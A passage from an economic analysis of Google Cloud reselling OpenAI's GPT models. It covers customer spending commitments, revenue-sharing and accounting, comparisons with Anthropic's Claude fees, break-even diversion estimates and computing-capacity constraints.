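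One common concession lets the customer reduce its commitment by 15 to 20 percent, although Google refuses any reduction in perhaps half the deals that Redress Compliance sees. With a 20 percent reduction, the firm in the example would owe nothing for the $20 million it didn't use, and buying GPT through Google would no longer save it any money. Another concession limits the shortfall to part of the discount that the customer received. A customer that promised $10 million and used $7 million might then owe about $700,000 instead of $3 million. (Redress Compliance sells advice to buyers, so it has a reason to stress both how harsh the standard terms are and how far a buyer can improve them.)

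Ending the contract early doesn't usually free a customer from paying. Google's standard terms let the customer terminate on written notice, but only "subject to any financial commitments", according to Redress Compliance's *GCP Exit Terms Buyer Guide 2026* (2026). Similarly, the *Order Form* that the satellite-imaging company Planet Labs signed with Google in 2016 let Planet Labs stop using the services at any time, but not cancel its obligation to pay the fees, including those for any committed purchases.

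Customers were counting other companies' software toward their Google Cloud spending commitments long before Google offered OpenAI's models. Redress Compliance describes a customer that has committed to spend $2 million a year and is on course to spend 85 percent of it. If the customer buys a $300,000 data tool through Google Cloud Marketplace, the purchase covers the remaining 15 percent. The tool is in effect free, because the customer would owe Google that money anyway.

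Under its published rules, Google Cloud counts 100 percent of a customer's Marketplace spending towards their commitment, except spending on professional services and anything that doesn't run on Google Cloud. The OpenAI models run on Google's infrastructure, and Google has said that spending on them counts.

Some contracts also cap how much of a commitment customers can meet with Marketplace purchases. Since June 2025, customers who buy through resellers have been able to meet up to 25 percent this way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google updates its Cloud Marketplace economics* (2025). Redress Compliance's *Commit Flexibility Buyer Guide 2026* (2026) gives a limit of up to 50 percent for software that customers buy directly, depending on the contract.

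A 25 percent cap would let the firm in the example count $25 million of Marketplace purchases, so its $15 million of GPT would fit. But if the firm already spends $20 million of its existing $80 million on other Marketplace software, only $5 million of GPT counts. Its total bill is $110 million, and it loses most of the saving. Redress Compliance adds that the discount a customer negotiates on Google's own services doesn't apply to Marketplace purchases. A firm that gets 30 percent off its storage would therefore pay the ordinary price for GPT, unless it has another kind of discount.

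### Flexible Savings Plans

Google Cloud's *Flexible Savings Plans* sets the discount on generative AI at 10 percent for customers that commit to spending a monthly sum for one year and 20 percent for those that commit for three. Some purchases, such as capacity reserved for several months, count towards that sum but get no further discount.

A company that commits to paying $800,000 a month for three years gets tokens that would normally cost $1 million a month. It can't cancel, so it owes $28.8 million in total. If it needs only $500,000 worth of tokens one month, it still pays $800,000, and the unused tokens don't carry over. If it needs $1.2 million worth, it pays the ordinary price for the last $200,000. The plan saves money only in months when the company uses more than 80 percent of the tokens it covers.

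Few companies can predict how much AI they will use in three years. In August, Google made it easier for them to find out by adding a pay-as-you-go option to Gemini Enterprise, with no minimum and with monthly limits that customers can set. Gerstenhaber told Axios that this gives companies "a very smooth on-ramp" before they make a larger commitment.

Companies also can't know which developer will have the best models in 2029. Because the plans cover other developers' models as well as Gemini, a customer doesn't have to bet on Gemini, only on using a lot of AI and being content to buy it from Google. Offering a choice of models probably helps Google most here, because customers can change models freely while they remain tied to its cloud. How much Google gains also depends on who pays for the discount when a customer spends its plan on GPT, and that is not public.

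### Where Google sells Gemini

If Google thought customers should have every model on whichever cloud they use, it would sell Gemini on other clouds as readily as it sells GPT on its own cloud. It does sell Gemini on one other cloud, Oracle's. The two companies announced in August 2025 that Oracle would offer Gemini, starting with Gemini 2.5. Oracle's customers can pay for it with Universal Credits from their Oracle contracts, much as Google's customers can use their commitments to pay for GPT.

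Kevin Ichhpurani, who ran Google Cloud's partnerships, told Evans (2025) in *Google Cloud and Oracle Leading AI Revolution* that Google was making its models accessible to companies "wherever they operate", as part of a "core strategy of meeting customers where they are". Brockman gave nearly the same reason for selling OpenAI's models through Google.

Amazon and Microsoft, however, appear to be exceptions. Google claims to be the only hyperscaler with Gemini, Claude and GPT, which implies that neither company sells Gemini. Google should know, because either would need its permission to sell it.

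Oracle's *Generative AI Service Partner* describes Oracle as the first hyperscaler other than Google to offer Gemini as a managed service, and OpenAI has offered its models to Oracle's cloud customers since June 2026. The claim that Google is the only hyperscaler with Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models can therefore be true only if Oracle doesn't sell Claude, or if Google doesn't count Oracle as a hyperscaler.

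Oracle was a fairly safe partner for Google. The two companies had already been working together across their clouds for ten months, and Evans notes that Amazon and Microsoft have much larger cloud businesses than either. A company that keeps its databases with Oracle may never have thought of moving them to Google, so selling it Gemini there is mostly extra business. Selling Gemini through Amazon would reach far more customers, but it would also remove one of their reasons for bringing AI projects to Google Cloud. (It is possible that Amazon or Microsoft didn't want Gemini, or not on Google's terms.)

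Google seems to offer as many models as it can on its own cloud, and to offer Gemini elsewhere only where that does little harm to Google Cloud's business. This makes commercial sense, and customers still benefit from the choice. It also suggests another motive for the OpenAI deal, since adding GPT let Google sell Gemini, Claude and GPT together, which Amazon and Microsoft apparently couldn't do. This advantage depends on how good Gemini is, because customers who want only Claude and GPT can get both from Amazon or Microsoft.

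## What Google earns when a customer picks OpenAI over Gemini

When a customer spends $100 on Gemini through Google Cloud, Google keeps the whole $100 and pays for the machines. If the customer spends it on GPT instead, Google has to pass some of it, probably most, to OpenAI. The deal can still make money if enough of the GPT customers would not otherwise have used Gemini on Google Cloud. The number needed depends on how much Google keeps from each kind of sale.

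The useful measure is contribution, the money Google keeps from a sale after subtracting the costs that sale causes. Those costs include running the model but not training Gemini, because Google has already paid for the training and another sale doesn't add to that expense.

### Where the income could come from

Google can charge a fee for the sale, earn money from the machines that run the OpenAI model, and sell the storage, databases, security and agent services that customers use with it. Google and OpenAI have confirmed part of the arrangement for each of these revenue sources, but they have not confirmed any amounts.

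| Possible source of income | What the companies have confirmed | What they have not disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fee or share of the sale | Customers buy through Google Cloud Marketplace and pay on their Google invoice | How much Google keeps |
| Machines that run the models | The models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure | Who pays for the machines, and at what price |
| Services around the models | Google's access controls, activity logs and data governance cover the models | How much more customers will buy because of GPT |

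Google's share of the price means little without knowing who pays for the machines. Suppose the machines for $100 of GPT usage cost Google $15 to run and would rent for $25. Under one contract, Google takes a 16 percent fee and OpenAI rents the machines. Google earns the $16 fee plus $10 of profit on the rent, or $26 in all. Under another, Google keeps 40 percent of the price and supplies the machines itself, which leaves it $25. Google earns almost the same from a 16 percent share as from a 40 percent share. (All these numbers are invented.)

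The two contracts differ in risk. Machines set aside for GPT cost money even when few customers use the model. OpenAI bears that cost if it rents the machines at a fixed price, and otherwise Google does.

Leone told Fried that the deal needn't hurt Gemini, because Google earns money from its platform, data services and security no matter whose model a customer picks. He is right that Google keeps this income, but selling GPT adds to it only when GPT brings in work that Google would not otherwise have had, such as a new purchasing agent with its own database. A retailer that already keeps its sales records on Google Cloud pays the same for storage after switching from Gemini to GPT.

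### Gross and net revenue

The revenue Google reports from a GPT sale will depend on a judgement about whether Google is the "principal", meaning the company that provides the service to the customer, or only an "agent" that arranges the sale for OpenAI. Suppose a customer pays Google $100 for GPT and Google passes $80 to OpenAI. As principal, Google reports $100 of revenue and $80 of costs, which is called gross accounting. As agent, it reports only the $20 it keeps as revenue, which is called net accounting. Google has $20 left either way, before the cost of any machines it supplies.

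Anthropic and OpenAI have reported revenue from sales through cloud providers in opposite ways, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. When a customer spends $1 on Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic reports the full $1 as revenue and counts the provider's share as a sales and marketing cost. When a customer spent $1 on OpenAI's models through Azure, OpenAI reported only the 20 cents or so that it received. US accounting rules permit both methods.

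The difference has led OpenAI to tell investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article by 龙 that relays Reuters reporting. Anthropic replies that it is the principal because it sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service.

Google has not said whether it will report GPT sales gross or net. It provides the API and makes the promises about data in its own name, which points towards gross accounting. But OpenAI may well set the price, and Anthropic considers itself the principal even for sales through cloud providers. If Google's customers spent $1 billion on GPT and Google kept 20 percent, its reported revenue would rise by $1 billion under gross accounting and by $200 million under net. Under gross accounting, a large jump in revenue could therefore come with very little profit.

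### What the clouds keep when they sell Claude

The best available evidence on what Google might keep comes from sales of Claude. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its dealings with cloud providers in its filings. Reuters obtained a confidential draft in September. As 龙 relays it, Amazon and Google handled about $2.16 billion of Claude sales in 2025, or 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11 percent in 2023. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million in fees for this, or roughly 16 cents per dollar of sales.

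EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces were bringing in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue by the time the company made its filing public on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, so about $7.8 billion came through the clouds. If the clouds still kept 16 cents per dollar, they earned about $1.25 billion in fees in those six months. The rate may have changed, though, because Anthropic sold more than three times as much in that period as in all of 2025 and could have bargained for better terms.

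The 16 cents almost certainly doesn't have to cover the machines. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135 percent in a year, which implies about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Anthropic's revenue in that earlier period was $1.163 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, so it cost about 88 cents to serve a dollar's worth of Claude. A cloud provider that paid for the machines out of a 16-cent fee would have lost heavily on every sale, so Anthropic must have paid for most of the computing separately.

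By the first half of 2026, the cost of serving a dollar's worth of Claude had fallen to about 15 cents. A cloud provider that sells Claude and also rents out the machines that run it probably earns money on both. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's operating margin, the share of revenue left after its running costs, was 36.2 percent in the third quarter. If Google earns that margin on the $15 of machine rental behind $100 of Claude usage, it makes about $5. Adding a $16 fee for the sale brings the total to perhaps $21. This estimate applies Anthropic's average costs to sales through Google, and some of the Claude usage that Google sells may run on machines that Anthropic rents elsewhere.

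Microsoft's old arrangement with OpenAI was far more favorable to the cloud provider. If OpenAI received about 20 cents of each dollar spent through Azure, Microsoft kept about 80, although it presumably had to cover the cost of running the models from its share. The 20-cent figure must refer to sales before April 2026, when those payments ended. Google has no stake in OpenAI and none of the exclusive rights Microsoft then held, so its terms are probably much closer to those it has with Anthropic.

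The 16 cents is also an average across Amazon and Google, whose rates may differ. For example, if Amazon handled three quarters of the 2025 sales and kept 15 cents per dollar, Google would have kept about 20 cents per dollar on the rest.

Cloud providers benefit from selling Claude in ways beyond the fee. They can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic warned investors that this could affect how these providers allocate computing capacity and promote its models. They also collect payments from customers. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60 percent of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. Google would presumably learn something similar about OpenAI's customers on its platform, which could help its Gemini salespeople.

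### Google's stake in Anthropic

Google's relationship with Anthropic goes well beyond selling its models, so Claude is an imperfect guide to GPT. The latest figure for Google's stake is 13.7%, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), published on 18 November. It projects what Google will own after Anthropic's share offering and a concurrent private share sale. Google will have little say in how Anthropic is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its strategic business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but generally no votes.

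Google is still adding to its investment in Anthropic. It bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The agreement also provides for up to $20 billion of further financing, subject to conditions, and limits Google's stake to 14.99 percent, though Google can waive the limit.

Google owns 13.7 percent of Anthropic, so a sale of Claude, unlike a sale of GPT, is worth more to Google than the fee it collects. Of $100 spent on Claude through Google Cloud, Anthropic keeps about $84 after the fee and about $69 after paying for the machines. Google's share of that $69 is about $9. Google doesn't receive the $9 in cash, because Anthropic spends the money on research and staff, but that spending should make Google's stake more valuable.

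It is unclear whether this makes the 16-cent figure too high or too low. Google might accept a low fee from Anthropic because it partly owns the company, in which case it would ask OpenAI for more. Anthropic and its cloud providers also negotiated over investments and very large purchases of computing, so either side could have conceded on the fee in exchange for something else. OpenAI buys computing from Google too, but nobody outside the two companies knows whether that affected the terms of the October deal.

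### How much Gemini usage Google can afford to lose

The main unknown is the diversion share, the share of OpenAI usage on Google Cloud that would otherwise have been Gemini usage there. If it is 30 percent, $30 of every $100 that customers spend on OpenAI's models would have gone to Gemini, and the other $70 is new to Google.

Let *g* be the contribution from $100 of Gemini usage, *o* the contribution from $100 of OpenAI usage, and *s* the contribution from the extra services that new usage brings with it. Let *d* be the diversion share. Google earns *o* on all the OpenAI usage. It earns *s* only on the part that is new, which is 1 − *d*, because customers who switch from Gemini were already buying those services. On the part that replaces Gemini, it loses *g*. The gain from $100 of OpenAI usage is therefore

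*o* + (1 − *d*)*s* − *dg*.

This is positive when *o* + *s* is greater than *d*(*g* + *s*). Selling OpenAI's models therefore pays as long as

*d* < (*o* + *s*) / (*g* + *s*).

With the invented values *g* = 50, *o* = 20 and *s* = 15, the limit is 35/65, or about 54 percent. If 30 percent of the OpenAI usage replaces Gemini, Google gains $20 + $10.50 − $15 = $15.50 on every $100. If 70 percent does, Google loses $10.50.

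If a customer buys no extra services, *s* is zero and the limit falls to 20/50, or 40 percent. That assumption will be right for many customers. A law firm that keeps its contracts on Google Cloud and already sends them to OpenAI for summaries might move its OpenAI spending onto its Google bill. Google would earn a fee, but the firm wouldn't use any more storage.

Based on the Claude figures, $20 seems a reasonable guess for *o*, but $50 seems too low for *g*. If it costs Anthropic about $15 to serve $100 of Claude, including its suppliers' profit, Google may be able to serve $100 of Gemini on its own machines for about the same or less. Gemini would then contribute $85 or more. But Google may charge less than Anthropic for similar work, which would leave it a smaller share of the price.

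| Contribution from $100 of Gemini usage | Limit on the diversion share if extra services contribute $15 | Limit with no extra services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | 54% | 40% |
| $70 | 41% | 29% |
| $85 | 35% | 24% |

The more profitable Gemini is, the less of its usage Google can afford to lose. If Gemini's profit is $85, the deal loses money when a little over a third of the OpenAI usage replaces Gemini usage, even if the rest brings in other business.

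The formula assumes that each dollar spent on GPT replaces a dollar spent on Gemini. Customers who switch may spend more than before, either because GPT costs more or because they find more uses for it. Suppose $100 of GPT replaces only $50 of Gemini. With the original values, Google then loses $25 of contribution from Gemini instead of $50, and the limit rises from 54 percent to about 88 percent. If GPT is cheaper for the same work, the limit falls. (The formula also assumes that Google has machines to spare, since using scarce chips for GPT could mean turning away other business.)

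### Customers who would have done something else

Customers had options besides using Gemini on Google Cloud or taking the work elsewhere, and some of these change the result a lot. The table uses the original invented values.

| What the customer would have done without GPT on Google Cloud | Google's gain from $100 of GPT usage |
| --- | --- |
| Used GPT elsewhere, and bought the extra services there | +$35 |
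| Used Gemini on Google Cloud | −$30 |
| Used Claude on Google Cloud | About $0, or −$9 counting Google's stake in Anthropic |
| Moved all its work to another cloud | +$120 |
| Paid Google for a commitment and left it unspent | −$80 |

The diversion share counts only spending that GPT takes from Gemini, but GPT can also take spending from Claude. If $30 of every $100 spent on GPT replaces Gemini and another $30 replaces Claude, only $40 is new to Google. Google's gain then falls from $15.50 to $5, and to about $2 after accounting for its stake in Anthropic. Customers who already use a competitor's model on Google Cloud seem especially likely to try GPT, so many Claude customers could switch.

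The most valuable customer is one who would otherwise have left Google Cloud altogether. If the rest of this customer's work contributes $100 for every $100 it spends on GPT, as assumed in the table, keeping the customer is worth $120. If such customers account for a tenth of the OpenAI usage, up to 74 percent of the rest could replace Gemini before Google lost money. This is probably the best financial argument for the deal, but it depends on customers being willing to move everything to another cloud for one model. Few are likely to do that when they can call OpenAI directly and leave their data where it is.

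Spending commitments can instead leave Google worse off, as with the firm that had $20 million left to spend. If a tenth of the OpenAI usage counts toward commitments that customers would have paid anyway, the limit on the rest falls from 54 percent to 40 percent. Google loses less if a customer would otherwise have spent the commitment on other Google services, because providing those would also have cost Google money. If those services earn Google Cloud's average margin of 36 percent, then on each $100 Google gives up $36 and earns $20 from GPT, leaving it $16 worse off.

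Neither company has published a diversion share, and Google may not have a good estimate yet. But by this calculation, if Google agreed to the deal for the direct income, it must have expected either that most of the OpenAI usage would be new to Google Cloud, or that a small part of it would come from customers with a lot of other business that Google could lose.

### Google Cloud's results before the deal

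Google Cloud was growing quickly when it made the agreement. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $30.71 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier, and its operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its operating margin a year earlier was about 24 percent. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, attributed the growth mainly to businesses' demand for AI infrastructure and services. Sales of systems built on TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, also contributed.

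None of this growth came from the October deal, which was announced three weeks after the quarter ended on 30 September. The deal won't add much to results for the last quarter of 2026 either, because of the limits on the preview.

Suppose Google's customers eventually spend $1 billion a quarter on GPT and Google keeps $200 million of it. That would add less than 2 percent to Google Cloud's third-quarter operating income, even if none of that spending replaced spending on Gemini. If Google counted only its $200 million as revenue, Google Cloud's margin would rise from 36.2 to 36.6 percent. If it counted the full $1 billion, the margin would fall to 35.7 percent, although the profit would be the same.

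Google Cloud doubled its revenue without selling GPT, while AWS, which sold OpenAI's models throughout the quarter, grew by 39 percent from a larger base. This is weak evidence against the idea that customers were leaving Google because they couldn't get GPT there. But large companies take a long time to move between clouds, and OpenAI's frontier models had been on Amazon for only a few months, so Google may have been acting to prevent losses that had not yet begun.

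Google Cloud's 36 percent margin may overstate what Google will earn from renting out its newest machines. Gerut reports that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centres, chips and other capital goods in the quarter, and that its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was minus $9.1 billion. Accountants spread the cost of a machine over the years it is in use, so much of that spending has yet to reduce Google Cloud's operating income.

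### The order backlog and the AI laboratories

Alphabet also reports a backlog, which is contracted revenue that it has not yet earned. The company-wide backlog was $567.7 billion at the end of September, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). At its third-quarter pace, Google Cloud would take more than four and a half years to earn that much.

A large part of the backlog comes from AI laboratories. Zinner explains that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through July 2033 and, with some exceptions, must make up the difference if it spends less. If Alphabet counts that whole minimum, Anthropic alone accounts for about a fifth of the backlog. Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity on Google's TPUs, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. Alphabet may not count any of this yet, because Google is only one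 of the suppliers and the amount depends on how much capacity they deliver. If Alphabet counted all of it, Anthropic's share of the backlog would approach half.

OpenAI rents computing from Google too, which adds to the laboratories' share of Google's backlog, but the size of its contract is not public. The backlog also includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

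Anthropic's minimum works out at about $16 billion a year. Amazon and Google together earned $351 million in fees from selling Claude in 2025. Even if those fees have since grown several times over, Anthropic is worth far more to Google as a buyer of computing than as a supplier of models to resell. The same could become true of OpenAI. Google could easily accept a small profit on GPT, or even a small loss, if the partnership led OpenAI to rent more of its machines. Anthropic promised to rent computing from Microsoft when Microsoft began selling Claude, but neither Google nor OpenAI has announced a similar promise as part of the October deal.

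## Whether serving OpenAI uses computing capacity that Gemini needs

The break-even calculation assumes that Google has idle machines. Running GPT-6 on an idle machine costs little beyond electricity. In the second half of 2026, however, customers wanted more computing than Google could supply. A machine that runs GPT-6 for an hour can't run Gemini in that hour, and Google can't rent it to anyone else. When machines are scarce, hosting GPT pays only if it earns Google more than the best alternative use of those machines would, an amount economists call the opportunity cost.

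### What a full data centre gives up

Suppose one machine can handle $100 of either GPT or Gemini usage in an hour, and that GPT contributes $20 and Gemini $50, as in the earlier invented example. Google could also rent the machine to a biotech company for $25 and, at its average cloud margin of 36 percent, make $9.

| What the machine would otherwise have done | Contribution given up | Google's gain from running GPT |
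| --- | --- | --- |
| Stood idle | $0 | +$20 |
| Worked for the biotech company | $9 | +$11 |
| Run Gemini | $50 | −$30 |

This makes a low diversion share less reassuring. When Google has machines to spare, serving a GPT customer who would never have used Gemini doesn't hurt Gemini. In a full data centre, that customer may take a machine that someone else was waiting to use for Gemini. A customer who switches from Gemini to GPT puts less strain on capacity, because the switch frees the machines that were running Gemini for that customer.

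Google can limit the loss by renting a replacement machine from another company. Suppose its own machine costs $15 an hour and a similar one from outside costs $30. Google runs GPT on its own machine and moves the Gemini customer to the rented one. Each hour, it earns $20 from GPT and pays an extra $15 to keep serving Gemini, leaving it $5 ahead. Hosting GPT becomes unprofitable once the outside machine costs more than $35 an hour. It would also become unprofitable if no outside machines were available, since Google would then have to turn the Gemini customer away.

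### OpenAI as a tenant since 2025

Google had already agreed to supply OpenAI with machines that it could have used itself. On 10 June 2025 Reuters reported that OpenAI would add Google Cloud as a computing supplier. The companies had finalised the agreement in May, and OpenAI wanted the capacity to train and run its models, according to IT Brew's *To meet massive compute demands, OpenAI calls on Google Cloud*. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, confirmed the partnership on Alphabet's second-quarter earnings call in July.

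It is not clear exactly what OpenAI rented. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just signed a surprise deal with Google* says the deal included Google's TPU chips, but IT Brew's account of the same Reuters report doesn't say which chips OpenAI would use.

Analysts at Scotiabank, a Canadian bank, called the agreement "a big win for Google's cloud unit" but noted continued worries that ChatGPT was a growing threat to Google's search business. Those worries were reasonable, but turning OpenAI away would have done little to protect search, because OpenAI could get computing capacity elsewhere. It had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres, in January, and it signed a $4 billion agreement with the cloud company CoreWeave that May.

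Chirag Dekate of the research firm Gartner told IT Brew that he was surprised only that the deal had taken so long. But he warned that Google would have to balance its TPUs between cloud customers and internal projects, such as those of DeepMind, the Google AI laboratory that develops Gemini. An unnamed source, in a remark Tom's Guide attributes to Reuters, said the deal was "less about rivalry and more about keeping hardware busy". That is a good reason to rent out idle machines, but by 2026 Google was short of computing capacity.

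Renting machines to OpenAI differs from selling its models in Model Garden. A customer that rents machines decides what to run on them, and can use them to train its next model as well as to answer requests. It usually pays for the capacity it reserves, even if it doesn't use it all. In Model Garden, the machines run finished models for Google's customers, who can send a million requests one day and none the next. If Google supplies those machines itself, it has to keep enough ready for the busy days.

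### How short of machines Google was

Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said on the July 2026 earnings call that Google had greatly increased its capacity over three years but that "the demand still outpaces that investment", according to StatementDog's transcript, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. She said the rest of the industry was short of supply too.

Pichai said on the same call that Google first allocates the computing it needs to develop frontier AI. It then gives priority to main products such as Search and YouTube, and to Google Cloud. Within Google Cloud, it gives priority to serving its own models and to core products such as data analytics and cybersecurity. For customers who want the chips themselves, Google was increasingly looking at placing TPUs in their data centres or in those of other companies.

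If Google follows this order strictly, serving GPT should mostly use machines that other companies would have rented for other work, as in the biotech case in the table. Pichai didn't say where other developers' models come in the order, but he did say Google would include them in the products it sells to businesses.

The order didn't fully protect Gemini. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in mid-October, about a week before it announced the OpenAI deal. Pichai told investors on 28 October that use of Argon on Google's developer platform grew 3.5 times as fast in its first week as use of Gemini 3 had, even though a shortage of computing held it back. His remarks appear in Chinese translation in 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Google was therefore preparing to host GPT-6 while it couldn't meet all the demand for its own new model.

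This is the best evidence that hosting OpenAI's models could hurt Gemini, but it doesn't show that OpenAI caused the shortage. The preview had barely begun, and Gemini's own growth explains much more of the shortage. Google's model APIs were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, up 40 percent in one quarter. The preview also lets Google limit how much GPT traffic it takes on, so a shortage of machines may be one reason it didn't open the service to everyone immediately, though neither company has said so.

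Google was already renting machines from other companies to fill the gap. Ashkenazi said in July that this would continue until more of Google's own capacity was ready, and would reduce Google Cloud's margin somewhat. On the October call, Alphabet again expected pressure on the margin as it used more outside capacity in the fourth quarter. Pichai had defended the practice, saying a few months of very high costs can be worthwhile if they win a multiyear contract. But he was talking about very large customers, and a bank that tries GPT-6 on some of its loan files doesn't offer Google a comparable contract.

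### Paying for more capacity

Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion of cash in the third quarter, $9.1 billion less than its capital spending of $51.4 billion. A $5.2 billion European fine accounts for more than half of the shortfall, and Alphabet also had to pay for TPU systems that it had not yet delivered to customers. Kurian said Google had signed contracts for all of those systems.

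Capital spending was $24 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to Gerut. Alphabet expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in all of 2026. *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Ashkenazi repeated a plan to spend more than $300 billion in 2027. The account of the call in 网易 mentions only a significant increase, so the exact figure is less certain than the increase itself.

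Alphabet is borrowing and selling shares to help pay for this. Its long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year, and in June it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion from investors by selling shares. It has also promised to make $924.4 billion of purchases in the coming years and to take on another $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not yet started, as Rijo reports from its quarterly filing. (The purchases include electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers.)

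Spending more doesn't immediately relieve a shortage of computing capacity. Alphabet spent almost $4 billion less in the third quarter than analysts had expected, even though it had customers waiting. It may have been unable to get data centres and chips fast enough, although one quarter's spending can also fall short because some bills arrive later than expected.

### What "dedicated infrastructure" reveals

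Google says the OpenAI models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure. "Dedicated" normally means that a provider reserves machines for one purpose. The main benefit is security, since this separates customers' requests to GPT from everything else Google runs. But it also means Google can't easily use those machines for Gemini when demand for GPT is low.

OpenAI mentions only Google Cloud's "high-performance infrastructure" and doesn't specify which chips Google uses. Nvidia's graphics processors seem more likely than Google's TPUs, because OpenAI has long run its models on Nvidia's chips and moving a model to a different kind of chip takes engineering work. Although Gemini is closely associated with TPUs, Pichai said in July that Google uses both kinds of chip to serve its own models to cloud customers. An Nvidia machine that runs GPT may therefore be one that could have run Gemini.

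Nor do the announcements say where the machines came from. Google could have found them in several ways.

| Where Google gets the machines for GPT | What happens to Gemini |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI gives up machines it already rents from Google | No loss, but OpenAI has fewer machines for its own work |
| Google takes them from its general stock | Gemini or another customer gets less if the stock is fully used |
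| Google rents them from another company | No loss unless Gemini needed the same outside machines, but Google probably pays more |
| Google orders new ones | No loss if suppliers can deliver extra machines; otherwise Gemini waits longer for its share |

The first arrangement is the only one that moves OpenAI's existing load without adding to it. Under the others, even a customer who already used GPT can add to the load. Suppose a law firm that used to send its documents directly to OpenAI now sends them through Google. This frees some of OpenAI's capacity, which may be at Microsoft or at Google. Even if it is at Google, OpenAI still has those machines under contract and will probably use them for something else. Google then has to find more machines for the law firm unless OpenAI gives some back.

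### How much capacity is at stake

Serving GPT probably takes little computing capacity. Suppose again that customers eventually spend $1 billion a quarter on GPT through Google, and that each dollar of usage costs about 15 cents to serve, as it does for Claude. The computing would then cost $150 million a quarter, which is about half a percent of Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue and about 4 percent of the average quarterly payment under Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google. Even if GPT cost three times as much to serve as Claude, the total would be only 1.5 percent of that revenue.

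Google Cloud's revenue includes storage and other services that don't need AI chips, so GPT's share of the scarce machines would be higher than its share of revenue. As a rough check, at an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, $1 billion buys 200 trillion tokens. Spread over a quarter, that is about 1.5 billion tokens a minute, or 5 percent of what Google's own model APIs handled in October. That would be noticeable, but those APIs had added about six times that many tokens a minute in the previous quarter.

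Hosting GPT uses chips that Gemini needs if Google takes the machines from its general stock, has more demand for Gemini than it can serve, and can't find replacements at a reasonable price. The source of the GPT machines is unknown. In October 2026, Google had unmet demand for Gemini. It could get at least some replacements, but at prices that reduced its profit margin.

The opposite argument is that OpenAI helps Google fill and pay for its data centres. This argument becomes more convincing if supply catches up with demand, because Google bears the cost of a machine over its working life whether or not anyone uses it. If Google spends $300 billion in 2027 and demand then falls short, GPT customers would help cover that cost. Google could also switch machines bought for GPT to Gemini later, provided Gemini runs well on them.

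Selling GPT through Model Garden, though, is a much less reliable way to fund construction than renting capacity to a company like Anthropic. Google can count on Anthropic's minimum payments when it orders machines, whereas customers who buy GPT by the token can stop at any time. Customers on a Flexible Savings Plan have committed to keep paying, but they can switch to Gemini, so their commitment doesn't depend much on OpenAI.

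The partnership would use much more of Google's capacity if it led OpenAI to rent more machines for itself. A contract as large as Anthropic's minimum would take about 27 times as much computing as the $1 billion of GPT sales in the example, measured by what Google's customers pay for computing. Google could use the guaranteed income to build data centres, but until they were ready it would have to find other machines for OpenAI, and DeepMind would be competing for them.

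## Whether selling OpenAI's models weakens Gemini

Even if Google had machines to spare, it could still lose Gemini customers by selling GPT in the same catalogue. It would also help a company that competes with it for consumers, because people now ask ChatGPT many of the questions they used to type into Google Search.

### How GPT could take business from Gemini

Until October, a Google Cloud customer who was slightly disappointed with Gemini had a good reason to keep it, because adding OpenAI as a supplier meant extra legal and security work. In a made-up example, an insurer spends $200,000 a year on Gemini and expects that GPT could do the same work for $170,000. If the legal and security work cost $50,000, the insurer would need 20 months to recover the expense. With GPT in Model Garden, it only has to test the new model. If the tests cost $10,000, it recovers the money in four months.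 Gemini is therefore easier to replace, even though GPT is no better than it was.

Customers can switch back to Gemini as easily as they switched to GPT. But Gemini starts with a large business on Google Cloud, while GPT starts with almost none, so Gemini can lose far more business at first.

OpenAI gains money too. In an earlier example, it ended up $50 better off for every $100 that customers spent on GPT through Google, and it will spend part of that on models that compete with Gemini. Engineers also learn how to get good results from GPT and may choose it again in their next job. OpenAI should not gain training data, given Google's promise about customers' prompts and answers.

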